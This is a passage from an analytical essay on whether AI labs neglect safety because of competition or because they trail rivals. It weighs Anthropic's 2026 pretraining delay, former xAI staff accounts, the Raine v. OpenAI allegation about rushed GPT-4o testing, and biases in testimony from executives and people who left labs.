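These clauses fit better with the view that competition lowers everyone's standards than with the view that trailing labs are the problem. But they are weak evidence against the second view, because no company would announce a plan to be less careful when it falls behind, even if it had one.

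### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. Its report on its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded that this model didn't meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since the report judged a single model and the statement to investors judged the direction of the company's research. The outside evaluator METR had found the call close as early as the summer. By METR's calculation, Anthropic's unpublished figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling.

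The first half of the lead clause applied if a highly capable model was imminent, but the second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Amodei wrote in the same month that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so he can hardly have thought Anthropic had such evidence. On that reading, the clause didn't require Anthropic to wait.

Anthropic waited anyway, and Amodei (2026) announced several voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic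 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

This was more caution than the policy required or the company had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz had concluded from its listing documents in October that the company wouldn't slow down alone and believed its business would lose to rivals if AI didn't speed up its research.

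The delay partly fits a position effect, because Anthropic had just set a record on the ECI and could wait more easily. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that American labs had become less worried about Chinese labs catching up. If that explains the delay, a longer lead produced more caution. But this is a guess, and Anthropic also held back its first chatbot in 2022, when it had no such lead.

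The six-week delay also slows progress less than its length suggests, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. They expect a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. They estimate that continuing this practice would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

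Anthropic would stay well ahead of some rivals even if it never made up the six-week delay. At the old rate of 14 ECI points a year, six weeks is worth 1.6 points, and its best model was 8 points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The delay therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a precaution meant losing the lead. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever took a long pause that seriously set it back. Delaying pretraining for six weeks while research continued meets that condition only partly, at best.

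Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, or whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anyone who saw the original schedule could tell. Outsiders can't see it, but the evaluators who now work inside the company may be able to.

Amodei's essay contains a reason why even a careful lab might hurry when it falls behind. He believes that a company with good practices can improve other companies' practices by example, and that this works better from the front, although being in front also speeds up the whole field. A manager who agrees could argue on safety grounds for shortening a delay that would cost the lab its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by Amodei's own account the example still works from second place. Even a lab that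 cares about safety has a stronger motive to rush the more influence it thinks it would lose by slipping to second.

### What former xAI staff describe

Former employees of xAI told The Verge in February 2026 that the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase." That passes the hoop test, since people inside the company believed it was behind its competitors. Musk's reported remark to Cursor's staff suggests he did too.

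But the same article supports a different explanation. According to the former employees, xAI's safety organisation was dead, and Musk was trying to make Grok more "unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. A founder with that view might have neglected safety even if his lab had been leading.

The remark about catching up does little to separate the two explanations, because any lab that is behind will have staff who say so. If such staff work at 90% of the trailing labs that neglect safety out of haste and 75% of those that neglect it for other reasons, the remark raises the probability of haste from 50% to only 55%. The remark about censorship is more specific, and Musk's public statements make it more credible. He wrote in December 2022, a few months before he founded xAI, that training AI to be "woke" was deadly, so xAI's trailing position can't have caused that opinion.

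Both explanations could still be partly true. A lab without the best model needs another way to attract users, such as a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals. Musk may have disliked restrictions from the start, and being behind may have made acting on that dislike more commercially useful.

Comparing individual precautions could help tell these explanations apart. Someone who objects to censorship has reason to remove filters on what a chatbot may say, but not to leave model weights poorly protected against theft or skip tests for dangerous abilities, because those precautions don't restrict users' speech. A developer in a hurry will skip whatever takes longest. If xAI was weak only on filters, Musk's views would be the better explanation. But the institute's reviewers also gave xAI a D− for risk assessment, so either haste or a more general lack of interest in safety must have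 played some part.

The 2026 lawsuit by the dismissed engineer Devin Kim raises the same problem. If a court accepts his allegation, that would establish that xAI's leaders resisted guardrails for Grok, but not why. Messages from the weeks before his dismissal might show the reason. Complaints from his managers that the guardrails would delay a release while a rival was ahead would support a position effect, while complaints that they would make Grok preachy would support the explanation based on Musk's views.

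### A launch one day before Google's

The most direct allegation that a lab cut safety testing because of a rival concerns OpenAI. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit filed in August 2025 over a teenager's suicide, his parents allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, after learning that Google would present new Gemini models the next day. They claim that OpenAI therefore squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI had told The Washington Post in July 2024 that it didn't cut corners on safety, though it acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams.

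If the allegation is true, it is close to conclusive evidence that competition led OpenAI to shorten its tests. It includes the rival's name, the two dates and the time lost, and few other reasons would explain a launch exactly one day before a competitor's event. But OpenAI led the ECI at the time, so it would have shortened those tests while it was ahead.

The best-documented accusation of this kind is about a leader that wanted to stay ahead, or at least to keep a rival from getting press attention. It supports the idea that a close rival makes labs careless, but not that being behind does. It also comes from one side in a lawsuit, and the parents' lawyers have reason to choose the account that makes OpenAI look worst. The original test plan and the messages about the launch date would show whether the accusation is true.

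### Convenient excuses and unhappy leavers

Blaming competition makes people look better, so a manager who never cared much for testing would rather say that rivals forced him to cut it, and a company that weakens a promise would rather blame the industry than its own priorities. Suppose 60% of managers who cut tests because of a rival blame competition, and so do 40% of those who cut them for other reasons. If both kinds of reason seemed equally likely beforehand, hearing a manager blame competition would raise the probability that a rival was the real reason from 50% to only 60%.

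A statement deserves more weight when it hurts the speaker, or when the speaker didn't expect outsiders to read it. Executives also adapt to their audience. They have a reason to emphasise what they have sacrificed when they write about safety, and to promise that they will keep up with rivals when they write for investors.

Accounts from people who leave a lab are biased in a different way, because employees who think the lab neglects safety may be more likely to leave and talk to reporters. For example, 50 of a lab's 1,000 employees might think it neglects safety because of its rivals. If 10% of them leave and talk to a reporter, and 1% of the other employees do, the reporter will hear from about 5 people who blame the race and 9 or 10 who don't. About a third of the sources will then hold a view shared by only 5% of the staff, and the reporter is most likely to use what those sources say.

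People who leave leading labs sometimes complain about safety too. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI was leading on the ECI the month he resigned, so similar complaints from former xAI staff don't by themselves show that being behind was the cause.

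Labs also differ in how freely former employees can talk. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that stops current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. A lab with such a rule may have more public critics than a more careless lab that keeps its former staff quiet. Researchers could compare labs more fairly by asking everyone who left each lab in a given year the same questions in confidence. Interviewers should ask which precautions the lab dropped, and when, before they mention rivals, so that people who never thought of the race don't adopt it as an explanation.
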